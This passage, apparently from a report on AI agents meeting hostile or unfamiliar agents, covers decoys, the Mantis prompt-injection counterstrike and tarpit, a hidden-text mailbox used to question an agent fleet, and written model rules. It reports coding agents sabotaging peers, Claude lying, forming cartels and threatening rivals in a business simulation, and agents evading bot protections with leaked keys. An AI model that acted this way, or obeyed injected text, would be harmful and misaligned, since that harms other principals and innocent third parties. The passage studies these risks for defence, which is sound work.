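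The political scientist Robert Axelrod, quoted in the reading notes *The evolution of cooperation* (2022), likewise wrote that the best level of forgiveness depends on the environment, and that generosity works well where the main danger is endless mutual recrimination. Grim, a philosopher, describes simulations by Nowak and Sigmund (1992) in which generous tit for tat finally prevailed over the ordinary version when players made random errors. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* adds that generous players could not succeed without harsher players to prepare the way, and that the harsher players then disappeared.

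Forgiveness alone would not have ended the conflict on the server, because the agents' orders were incompatible. In the game, the feud starts with an error, so one act of forgiveness can restore cooperation, but a forgiving agent on the server would have had its work overwritten again as soon as a peer resumed its task. Retaliation on the server also grew harsher with each exchange, whereas tit-for-tat only returns a defection. And an agent that locks out its rivals ends the game, because they can no longer respond. Forgiving the first overwrite would still have helped by giving the agents time to learn one another's orders.

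### Peers that think differently or mean harm

All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, which may have made agreement easier, because a Mythos 5 agent that was ready to make peace faced two others that were likely to be ready as well. But sharing a model is not enough to bring peace, since copies of the older models kept fighting. It can also lead agents to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all settled on one strategy and defected together, which sharply reduced their rewards.

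Anthropic expects agents' behavior to vary more in real use, partly because not all of them will be Claude models. A useful next test would put one Mythos 5 agent on a server with two Sonnet 4.6 agents. If the Sonnet agents lock it out while it is writing an apology, that would suggest the 98% depended heavily on which agents shared the server. Ideally, independent researchers would run the test, since Anthropic was studying its own models and, as *The Agents Called a Truce* notes, published no formal paper or code.

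None of the agents on the server was a true saboteur, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that makes peace easily would also make peace with an enemy. An agent can limit that risk by offering a truce in which it stops interfering, keeps a backup of its work and asks a human to decide. It then loses little if the peer turns out to be hostile. Removing its defences before the peer has stopped interfering is much riskier. Krell also warns that an attacker could start a fight without compromising any agent, by changing the shared environment so that an agent sees hostility in it.

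Training agents to stand up to hostile peers may make needless conflicts more likely. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training meant to help Claude resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. It is therefore unclear how much of the behaviour came from learning to resist adversaries. Anderson writes that researchers are far from knowing how to build agents that both resist exploitation and avoid turf wars.

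## Deceiving or striking back at hostile agents

The coding agents on the shared server sabotaged one another over conflicting orders. A truce could end that fight because none of them had harm as a goal, but a real attacker has no reason to accept one. The target of a real attack can block the attacker, deceive it or counterattack. Deception and counterattack cover three practices, which differ in how far they reach.

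| Practice | Where it takes effect | What happens if the visitor was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | On the defender's own system | The visitor loses time and may look like an attacker |
| Misleading text | In what the visiting agent believes | The agent acts on falsehoods at its principal's expense |
| Counterattack | On the machine the visitor runs on | An innocent owner loses data or control of the machine |

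### Decoys that detect attackers

A honeypot is a fake or deliberately vulnerable system that a defender sets up for attackers to find. Its main advantage is that honest visitors have little reason to touch it. The detector in the earlier example flagged 5% of honest agents, so only 27% of the agents it flagged were hostile. Suppose a honeypot attracts only half of hostile agents but just one in 1,000 honest agents. If 2% of agents are hostile, about 91% of those it catches are hostile, though it misses many more attackers than the detector does.

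A decoy can also measure how many attackers are language-model agents. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) put vulnerable servers on the open internet with prompt injections that an AI agent might obey, and analysed the timing of the attackers' responses. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts.

With so few agents, even a tiny error rate matters. If the test had misclassified one in 100,000 ordinary attempts as an AI agent, it would have produced about 81 false alarms. It could also have missed agents that ignored the injections. The count is from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how common such attackers are now.

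Newer decoys can identify an agent without an injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that offer a reward, such as a set of credentials, but first require the agent to do something that helps identify it. For example, a service may require a written record of a proposed change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the record helps show which model wrote it. The services also test which harness the agent uses, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, for instance by measuring how long it waits for a slow reply.

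In two of these traps, the method picked the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. In a separate experiment, it picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the stated names became much less useful for identifying them, but the agents' writing still helped. Knowing the model can help a defender link attacks or choose a defence, but it does not reveal who is using the model.

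Attackers can avoid decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified 97% of well-known honeypots when its prompt listed the signs to look for, compared with 19% without the list. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for evaluating honeypots, normally allows its attacking agents to report a decoy and leave. A decoy no longer wastes an attacker's time once the attacker recognises it, but it may still send the attacker elsewhere. That helps the defender unless the next target is also theirs.

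### Turning prompt injection against the attacker

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, one of the first systems to use prompt injection against attacking agents. An attacking agent has to read its target's responses to decide what to do next, so the target can put instructions in them.

Mantis first attracts the agent to a decoy, such as a fake file server or login page. If the agent exploits the decoy's weakness, Mantis responds with added text that the agent reads but people don't normally see. The text presents the next step as a way to complete the attack. Pasquini and his co-authors found this more effective than telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

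The defender chooses one of two aims in advance:

- **A tarpit** keeps the agent busy. It sends the agent through an endless set of fake folders with promising names, and can list thousands at a time to raise the attacker's computing bill.
- **A counterstrike** gets the agent to open a connection that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three vulnerable training machines from Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Three open-source attacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to retrieve a secret string within 30 rounds. The researchers chose very easy machines because any defence would look good against an agent that was likely to fail anyway. They ran each combination of agent, model, machine and defence ten times.

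Without Mantis, the attackers found the string in 134 of 150 runs (89%). The defender won a run only if the attacker failed and Mantis also achieved its aim. Adding up the main results by type of defence gives:

| Defence | Runs the defender won | Runs the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Counterstrike, file-server decoy | 148 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Counterstrike, login-page decoy | About 135 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
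| Tarpit, file-server decoy | 143 of 150 | 5 of 150 |

Pasquini and colleagues report an overall success rate of about 95%. Most failures occurred when an agent couldn't exploit the decoy after several attempts and tried another service, which could be the one with the real weakness. A decoy therefore has to be easier to attack than the system it protects.

These results show that the attacking agents of 2024 were easy to mislead, but not that a counterstrike is necessary, because the tarpit stopped nearly as many attacks without touching the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues write that agents in the tarpit would keep exploring indefinitely, but each run lasted at most 30 rounds, and an operator who noticed the rising bill could stop an agent at any time.

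The attackers were also not expecting Mantis. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about Mantis could filter out its standard phrases, tell the attacking agent to avoid Mantis's decoys, or have a person supervise the agent. They argue that supervision would still make attacks more expensive and harder to run at scale.

There appears to be no published repeat of the test with newer models, so the 95% figure may no longer hold. Pasquini and Reworr, two of the people behind the early decoys, now doubt that injections will remain reliable. In a 2026 paper, they and their colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions, which is one reason they designed traps that work without injections. They also mention two newer systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, which try to hold an attacker's attention with fake material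 that adapts to the attacker's earlier actions.

As models get better at ignoring hidden instructions, prompt injection becomes less effective against hostile agents, but ordinary users are also better protected from attackers who use the same technique.

### A false mailbox for a fleet of agents

Investigators can also use deception to question agents whose owner is unknown. In October 2026, the research group Swarmchasers tried this on agents that were still running. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky et al., 2026) describes agents on Tencent's cloud platform that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba.

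The agents were trying to answer everyday questions, such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get around its bot protections and used access keys that other people had exposed online. The researchers called them a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that the agents coordinated.

The group published a preliminary report on 4 October and soon saw signs that the agents had read it. According to Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), the agents had started using the researchers' term "fleet". The researchers then added text to the report that human readers could not see. The hidden text offered agents a service that would pass their requests for web data to an agent able to operate a computer.

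The researchers ran the service themselves with help from a Claude agent. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the hidden text also made false claims, including that the service had already helped other agents. The day after setting up the mailbox, the researchers found about ten messages in it.

The replies varied in value:

- **Task.** One agent wrote that it was checking a public fact about a tourist site for its operator, which matched the requests the researchers had seen.
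- **Location.** The same agent confirmed that it ran in a restricted Tencent environment, but refused to give details of its processes or network for security reasons. The name it gave for this environment matched the one in the fleet's network traffic.
- **Identity.** Several agents claimed to be Anthropic's Claude. The researchers analysed their writing and concluded that this was unlikely. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* gives their preferred explanation, which is that the agents had instructions of the kind used in Anthropic's coding software, telling them to call themselves Claude Code.

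The replies were therefore most useful where the researchers had other evidence to check them against. The false claims to be Claude also expose a possible weakness in the *Shibboleth* traps. Those traps accept a plausible model name if an agent gives one and analyse its writing only if it does not, so they could misidentify an agent that is sincerely wrong about its own identity.

To get answers, the researchers had to help in return. The agent that described its task thanked them after their count of six map labels matched its own, and reported that the task was complete. They had helped it check data from a service that was trying to keep such agents out. This did little harm when the question was about a tourist site, but helping an agent that was seeking stolen passwords would be hard to justify.

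Hidden text can also reach the wrong agents. An honest assistant sent to summarise the report might have written to the mailbox about its user's work. The researchers reduced this risk by asking agents to leave out confidential information such as passwords and keys. A counterstrike like the one in Mantis would do more harm to an agent it caught by mistake.

### When the defender's agent takes the bait

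A defending agent that reads hostile material can be attacked through the same weakness that Mantis exploits in attackers. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) introduces "Friendly Fire", an attack that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated in July 2026 against popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When someone uses one of these agents for cyber defence, the attack can make it run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

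The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed in practice. Even so, it weakens the case for having an agent investigate an intruder. The agent would have to read whatever the intruder left behind, and an agent with enough access to strike back could do serious damage if the intruder took it over.

Mantis largely avoids this danger because it picks its injections from a prepared list and does not need a language model to interpret the attacker's behaviour. The Swarmchasers' mailbox was more exposed because a Claude agent helped handle messages from unknown agents. None of the exchanges described above contained an attack, but a more hostile fleet could have used its replies to attack the Claude agent.

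### Whose machine would a counterattack hit?

Mantis treats an agent's decision to exploit a decoy as confirmation of malicious intent. This inference can fail. The agents in the Amap fleet had harmless questions to answer, yet they used leaked keys when ordinary requests failed. A decoy that offered a leaked key might well have caught them, which would have shown that they were willing to break rules, but not that anyone had sent them to attack.

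The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports Tencent's later statement that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that its review found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent also denied that the activity came from its own Hunyuan models. This is Tencent's account of its own conduct, but it contradicts Tom's Hardware's earlier *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, which reported that the fleet probably used Tencent's models, partly because of a name in its network traffic.

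Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) summarises why the preliminary report was cautious about that evidence: anyone can rent cloud servers, whoever runs a proxy (a machine that relays traffic) chooses its name, and no record identified the model. Tencent's statement supports the link to its infrastructure but not to its models.

A defender who strikes back has to identify the right machine as well as the right organisation. The fleet sent many of its requests through urlquery.net, a public service for checking suspicious links, and used the service's browser to run its programs. It also routed traffic through a translation service. If Amap had attacked the machines contacting it, it could have damaged these services without affecting the agents.

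Requests made with another company's leaked key returned real map data. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* adds that the researchers could not tell whose account paid for those requests. A defender that used the key to identify the attacker would have blamed a company that was itself a victim.

Blocking a machine is much safer than attacking it. Let q be the chance that the machine belongs to the attacker. Suppose blocking is worth 8 whoever owns it, because it stops the traffic either way. Counterattacking is worth 10 if the attacker owns the machine, but does 90 worth of harm if someone else does. Its expected value is

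10q − 90(1 − q) = 100q − 90.

This is more than 8 only if q is above 98%. At 95%, counterattacking is worth 5, so blocking is still better. The threshold would be lower if blocking were less effective, for example because the attacker could switch to new machines within seconds. But an attacker that can replace machines that quickly also loses less when a defender disables one.

### How counterattacks escalate

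Even a counterattack on the right machine may provoke a stronger response. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe how this could happen between two states using AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent might learn that aggressive methods get through defences faster, while the defending agent might learn that striking back protects its network better than waiting. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, each agent could keep provoking the other into more aggressive action.

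This scenario is hypothetical. The coding agents on the shared server did escalate, but none of them set out to attack. SIPRI also points to the flash crash of 2010, when escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market.

In a simple model of retaliation, the first attack does 1 unit of harm and each response does k times as much harm as the one before. If k is below 1, the conflict dies down and the total harm approaches 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k = 0.5 and 5 when k = 0.8. If k is 1.2, the total grows without limit, and the tenth response does about 6.2 times as much harm as the first attack.

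A defender that overestimates the harm it has suffered can push k above 1 without meaning to. If it tries to return 80% of the harm but thinks an attack was 50% worse than it was, k is 1.2. Decoys and blocking do nothing to the attacker's machines, so they give the attacker much less to respond to. A tarpit may still provoke the attacker by wasting its money.

Requiring a person to approve each counterattack can break the cycle of retaliation, but it removes most of the speed that makes an automated response attractive. The defender can limit the harm from this delay by blocking the attacker while waiting for approval.

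### Where the law draws the line

US and UK law both distinguish between what defenders do on their own systems and what they do on other people's. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Its definition of a protected computer includes most machines connected to the internet. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly transmits code or a command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable.

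Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Both statutes make some allowance for law enforcement, but these offences contain no exception for a private victim who strikes back.

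A defender can authorise access to its own machines, so running a decoy on them is not normally an offence under these laws, though privacy law may limit what the decoy records. The Mantis counterstrike does fall under these offences, because it gives the defender control of someone else's machine. It probably makes no difference that the attacker's agent opened the connection. The UK offence expressly includes causing a computer to perform a function, and a defender would struggle to argue that an agent it had tricked could give permission on the owner's behalf.

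Pasquini and colleagues ran their 2024 tests only in controlled environments because of these legal and ethical problems. *Say Shibboleth*, also by Pasquini and colleagues, describes methods such as the counterstrike as not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back. It puts BlackSea, a system that gains control of an attacker's machine through booby-trapped files on a decoy, in the same group.

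Misleading text is harder to classify. A false file on the defender's own server is part of a decoy, and asking a visiting agent about its task is just asking a question, but text designed to make the agent retrieve private data from its own machine is closer to unauthorised access. A tarpit falls in between, because its content is all on the defender's system but its purpose is to use up the attacker's resources. A court might also treat a tarpit that only keeps an agent busy differently from one built to overload the agent's computer.

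A defender that is not allowed to interfere with a machine can still give the evidence to the machine's owner, its hosting company or the police, who can act on it. After the Swarmchasers published their findings, Tencent said it was tightening its network controls and its monitoring of agents.

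## Written rules and design choices for deployments that meet untrusted agents

The law prohibits most counterattacks, but companies can decide how else their agents should respond to untrusted agents. A developer writes rules for its model's behaviour, and the company that deploys the model decides what the agent can access, whom it can message and who can stop it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

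Like Anthropic, OpenAI tells its models not to take orders from an agent that isn't a principal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version that already had models treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than orders.

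OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared it with the old version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks and wants its models to flag evidence of compromised oversight. It also tells them not to get around a restriction by delegating, as the hostile agent in BAD-ACTS did when it got other agents to take actions it couldn't take itself. The new rule applies to the agent making the request, so the agent receiving it still has to judge whether to comply.

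Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. A user might tell a model to accept some disruption to other agents' work. thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

Both companies also want their models to be honest with the other side. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and to apply the same values when dealing with AI systems. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The model learns that only bereaved travellers are exempt. It may not invent a death in the family, and must admit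 that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

These rules leave several things open:

- **Evidence.** Anthropic doesn't say how much evidence Claude needs before it treats another agent as adversarial. The coding agents on the shared server quickly assumed hostility, and they were wrong.
- **Reporting.** Anthropic's passage on other agents doesn't say whether Claude should warn peers, tell its principal or end the conversation. OpenAI's rule on flagging compromised oversight may not cover a dishonest seller, which can cheat a buyer without touching anyone's oversight.
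- **Orders from above.** When one Claude agent directs others, they treat it as a principal. It treats their replies as information, so a compromised subordinate can't give it orders, but a compromised manager can give orders to them. Claude may refuse a harmful order from a principal, but it first has to recognise the harm, which the agents in the chemistry laboratory often failed to do.
- **Labelling.** In OpenAI's system, the application labels each message with its source. A developer who passes on a stranger's message as ordinary user text gives the stranger a user's authority.

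Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance on systems with several AI models, but better wording would not guarantee good behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### Guidance from governments

In August 2026, the Australian AI Safety Institute released research by the Gradient Institute on agents that deal with one another. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, summarises its advice for three settings:

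| Setting | Who can set the rules | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation's own agents | That organisation | Test the agents together as a system |
| Agents of several known organisations | The organisations jointly | Agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation before the agents start |
| Open environments, such as the web | Nobody | Assume that other agents may attack, manipulate or be incompatible, and limit what your own agent can access |

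Testing agents together matters because a failure may arise only when they interact. A company that tested each of the three coding agents alone would have seen each one doing its job. The advice for open environments also sensibly treats incompatibility as a danger alongside attack, since an honest but unfamiliar agent with conflicting instructions can do similar damage.

The United States is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing identity standards might need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed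 project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. It would also study how to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the authority for it. Companies that deploy agents before such standards exist have to choose their own safeguards.

### Establishing who is present

An agent that can't verify who sent a message has to rely on how the message sounds. An agent named Ash handed control to a researcher who had copied its owner's display name, and agents in Emergence AI's towns believed a memo that only appeared to come from the town hall.

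Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends cryptographic identity for high-risk systems. In a typical scheme, each agent gets a secret key when it registers and uses it to sign its messages. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Microsoft also warns against giving an agent extra permissions based on a role it claims to have.

A signature shows which agent sent a message, but a compromised agent can still sign harmful messages. Signatures alone would not have exposed the three fake auditors on Microsoft Research's platform either, because one attacker can register three keys. Credentials that also named a verified owner would have shown that the three had the same owner, unless the attacker could obtain several owner identities.

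Verifying identity doesn't help an agent that doesn't know whom to expect. Each of the three coding agents needed a list from their operator with the two other agents converting the same program, their different orders, and a person who could settle the conflict. Each agent would then have had an innocent explanation the first time a peer overwrote its work.

The list should leave out technical details. Microsoft's testers could often learn about an agent's tools or approval process just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on this information. Nobody can compile a complete list in an open environment, so an agent shouldn't treat a missing name as proof of hostility.

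### Limiting what a message can do

If agents treat peer messages as information rather than instructions, a message can't spread merely by telling each recipient to forward it. But a model may not follow this rule every time, so the software around it should also keep trusted instructions separate from outside text. It must keep them separate when an agent saves something to memory, too. Microsoft's testers found that a single successful injection could plant instructions that the agent carried into later sessions.

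Narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent is fooled. Clubic reports that in the new Model Spec's example, a model booking a business trip to London has a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and may not exceed either even if that would benefit the user. A payment service that blocks spending above $4,000 is safer than a written limit because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Permissions can still fail when agents pass work to one another, because an agent with few permissions can persuade one with more to act for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The software can prevent it by applying the requester's limits to the whole chain of requests. If an agent that may spend $100 asks another agent with a $5,000 limit to buy something, the purchase should still be limited to $100.

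Microsoft Research recommends limits on how many times agents can forward a message and how often they can act. A limit of two forwards would have stopped the self-spreading message on its platform after three agents instead of six. If each agent had forwarded it to three others, it could have reached 364 agents in five rounds without the limit, or 13 with it.

A forwarding limit is easy to evade if the software recognises only exact copies. Compromised agents in the chemistry laboratory reworded the attacker's instruction, and the "onboarding buddy" on Microsoft Research's platform wrote its own questionnaire. Rate limits don't have this weakness, but they slow honest agents too and have to cover every kind of action. The platform's 30-minute wait between posts didn't stop one agent from flooding the smear thread with comments.

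### Records and temporary isolation

A victim may see only the last message in a chain, so Microsoft Research recommends that platforms record which agents sent what to whom. Such a record could have traced the questionnaire to the attacker's message instead of leaving the go-between to take the blame. It can also expose false claims, as when one agent on the platform reported that it had already verified a request but the system's logs did not support this. But a complete record collects the principals' private information in one place, so the platform has to restrict access to it.

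Records also make it easier to reverse a mistaken isolation. In the earlier detector example, 18 of the 67 flagged agents were hostile and 49 were honest. Suppose a hostile agent does 10 units of harm per hour while connected, and isolating an honest agent does 1 unit of harm per hour. If one person reviews the cases one at a time, taking ten minutes for each, agents wait an average of about 5.7 hours for a decision.

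Isolating all 67 agents until their reviews would lose about 280 in honest work, while leaving them connected would allow about 1,020 in harm from the hostile ones, so the platform should isolate first and review afterwards. Without a review, the isolation would be permanent, and the loss would be 9,800 if each honest agent would otherwise have worked another 200 hours.

Planted accusations weaken the case for acting first. If an attacker gets another 100 honest agents flagged, the average wait rises to 14 hours. Isolation then causes about 2,090 in harm and prevents about 2,520, so it is still worthwhile, but only just. To justify isolation, a hostile agent now has to do at least 8.3 times as much harm per hour as isolating an honest one does, up from 2.7 times. The length of the wait doesn't change these ratios, though a longer wait makes each mistake more harmful.

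The platform can reduce the loss by isolating an agent only partly. For example, it could block outgoing messages and payments from an agent suspected of spreading an attack but let the agent continue its other work. This doesn't help if the agent's job is to send messages or payments. An agent suspected of stealing data should also lose access to the data.

### Who should decide

The agent can react at once but has access only to its own conversations. The platform can detect patterns across many agents but may not have information about what their principals want. A human can find out about orders and business relationships but is slow and can review only a limited number of cases.

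An agent should therefore be free to refuse a deal, ask for evidence or pause its dealings with a peer, because these steps can be reversed and mostly risk its own principal's interests. The platform should handle temporary isolation. Agents shouldn't be able to exclude a peer by vote, because the smear campaign showed how easily an attacker can steer such a vote. A human should decide whether to exclude a peer permanently, accuse it publicly or take any action that could damage someone else's system.

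Anthropic's discussion of rules and judgement supports this division. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but favours clear rules when mistakes would be severe, when judgement may be unreliable or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions can apply to an irreversible action against a suspected attacker, but usually none of them applies to asking a peer another question.

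Human approval isn't reliable either. In a year of attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft's testers exploited ways around it more consistently than any other weakness, though Microsoft gives no success rates. The testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Some systems let the model decide whether to ask for approval, and the testers exploited the fact that it sometimes didn't. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result without any human involvement after the agent had started.

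Microsoft recommends that fixed software rules determine when an agent must ask for approval, and that the strictest approvals apply to actions that are hard to reverse or affect many people. The reviewer should see every part of a combined action. The reviewer's summary should come from the commands the agent is about to run, because a compromised agent could describe a dangerous action as routine. Asking less often about minor actions leaves reviewers more attention for serious ones.

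### A purchasing agent meets an unknown seller

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs 1,000 machine parts. Its usual supplier charges $10 each. An unknown seller agent offers them for $8, asks for the full $8,000 in advance, and claims that the offer ends today because other buyers are waiting. It names two other agents as references.

If the seller is honest, the company saves $2,000. If the seller is a fraud, the company loses $8,000 and still has to buy from its usual supplier. By the b/(b + c) rule, the agent should pay only if the chance of fraud is below 20%. If it estimates 30%, it should not pay, and praise from referees the seller chose doesn't lower that estimate.

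**Refusing** costs the company nothing compared with its usual arrangement, because it can still buy the parts for $10 each. If the usual supplier had run out and refusing meant closing the factory, the agent could justify taking more risk.

**Checking independently** means contacting the seller's company through details from an official register, not from the seller. Suppose this takes a day, costs $100 in staff time, catches 90% of frauds and passes every honest seller. If the offer is still open the next day, checking is worth

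0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 8,000 − 100 = $1,060.

The check is worth $360 even if half of honest sellers withdraw their offers overnight. The deadline would justify refusing without a check only if more than about 76% of them withdrew. At worst, waiting costs the company a discount, so urgency is a poor reason to pay without checking.

**Trading with a small stake** means buying 50 parts at a time for $400 and paying for each batch only after the previous one has arrived and passed inspection. The company can then lose no more than $400, and the plan's expected value is 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 400 = $1,280. A single trial order would be less safe, because a fraudulent seller could deliver it and then take payment for the other 950 parts without delivering them.

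The limit should apply to the total money outstanding with one seller, because a limit on each payment wouldn't stop the seller from collecting $400 twenty times before delivering anything. Small orders also mean extra deliveries, and if each one costs more than about $17, checking is the better choice.

The table shows how the values change if the company could recover 90% of a fraudulent payment, or if fake parts could do serious damage:

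| Choice | Payment not recoverable | 90% of payment recoverable | Fake parts would cause a $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay in full now | −$1,000 | $1,160 | −$58,600 |
| Check, and honest offers stay open | $1,060 | $1,276 | −$4,700 |
| Check, and half of honest offers lapse | $360 | $576 | −$5,400 |
| Buy in small batches | $1,280 | $1,388 | −$58,600 |

If the payment can be recovered, buying in small batches is still best. If the seller will sell only the whole order and more than about 8% of honest offers would lapse overnight, paying at once is better than checking first. The agent should verify the refund terms with the payment provider, because a dishonest seller could also promise a refund.

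The agent should refuse if fake parts could cause a $200,000 loss. The discount is then worth the risk only if the chance of fraud is below 1%, but a seller that passes the check still has about a 4% chance of being a fraud. Small orders don't help, because they limit only the payment. A fake part in the first batch could pass inspection and cause the whole loss.

The agent can combine **reporting** with any of these choices, but its wording should match the evidence. At first, it should tell its principal about the offer, the deadline and the unverified referees without calling the seller a fraud, since the seller is still 70% likely to be honest. For the same reason, a public warning would probably harm an honest business.

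A failed check is stronger evidence. If the check also wrongly fails 5% of honest sellers, a seller that fails it is about 89% likely to be a fraud. The agent should then send the messages and the check's result to the platform, which can see whether the seller and its referees share an owner. The platform can suspend the seller's payments until a person reviews the case, and restore them if the check was wrong.
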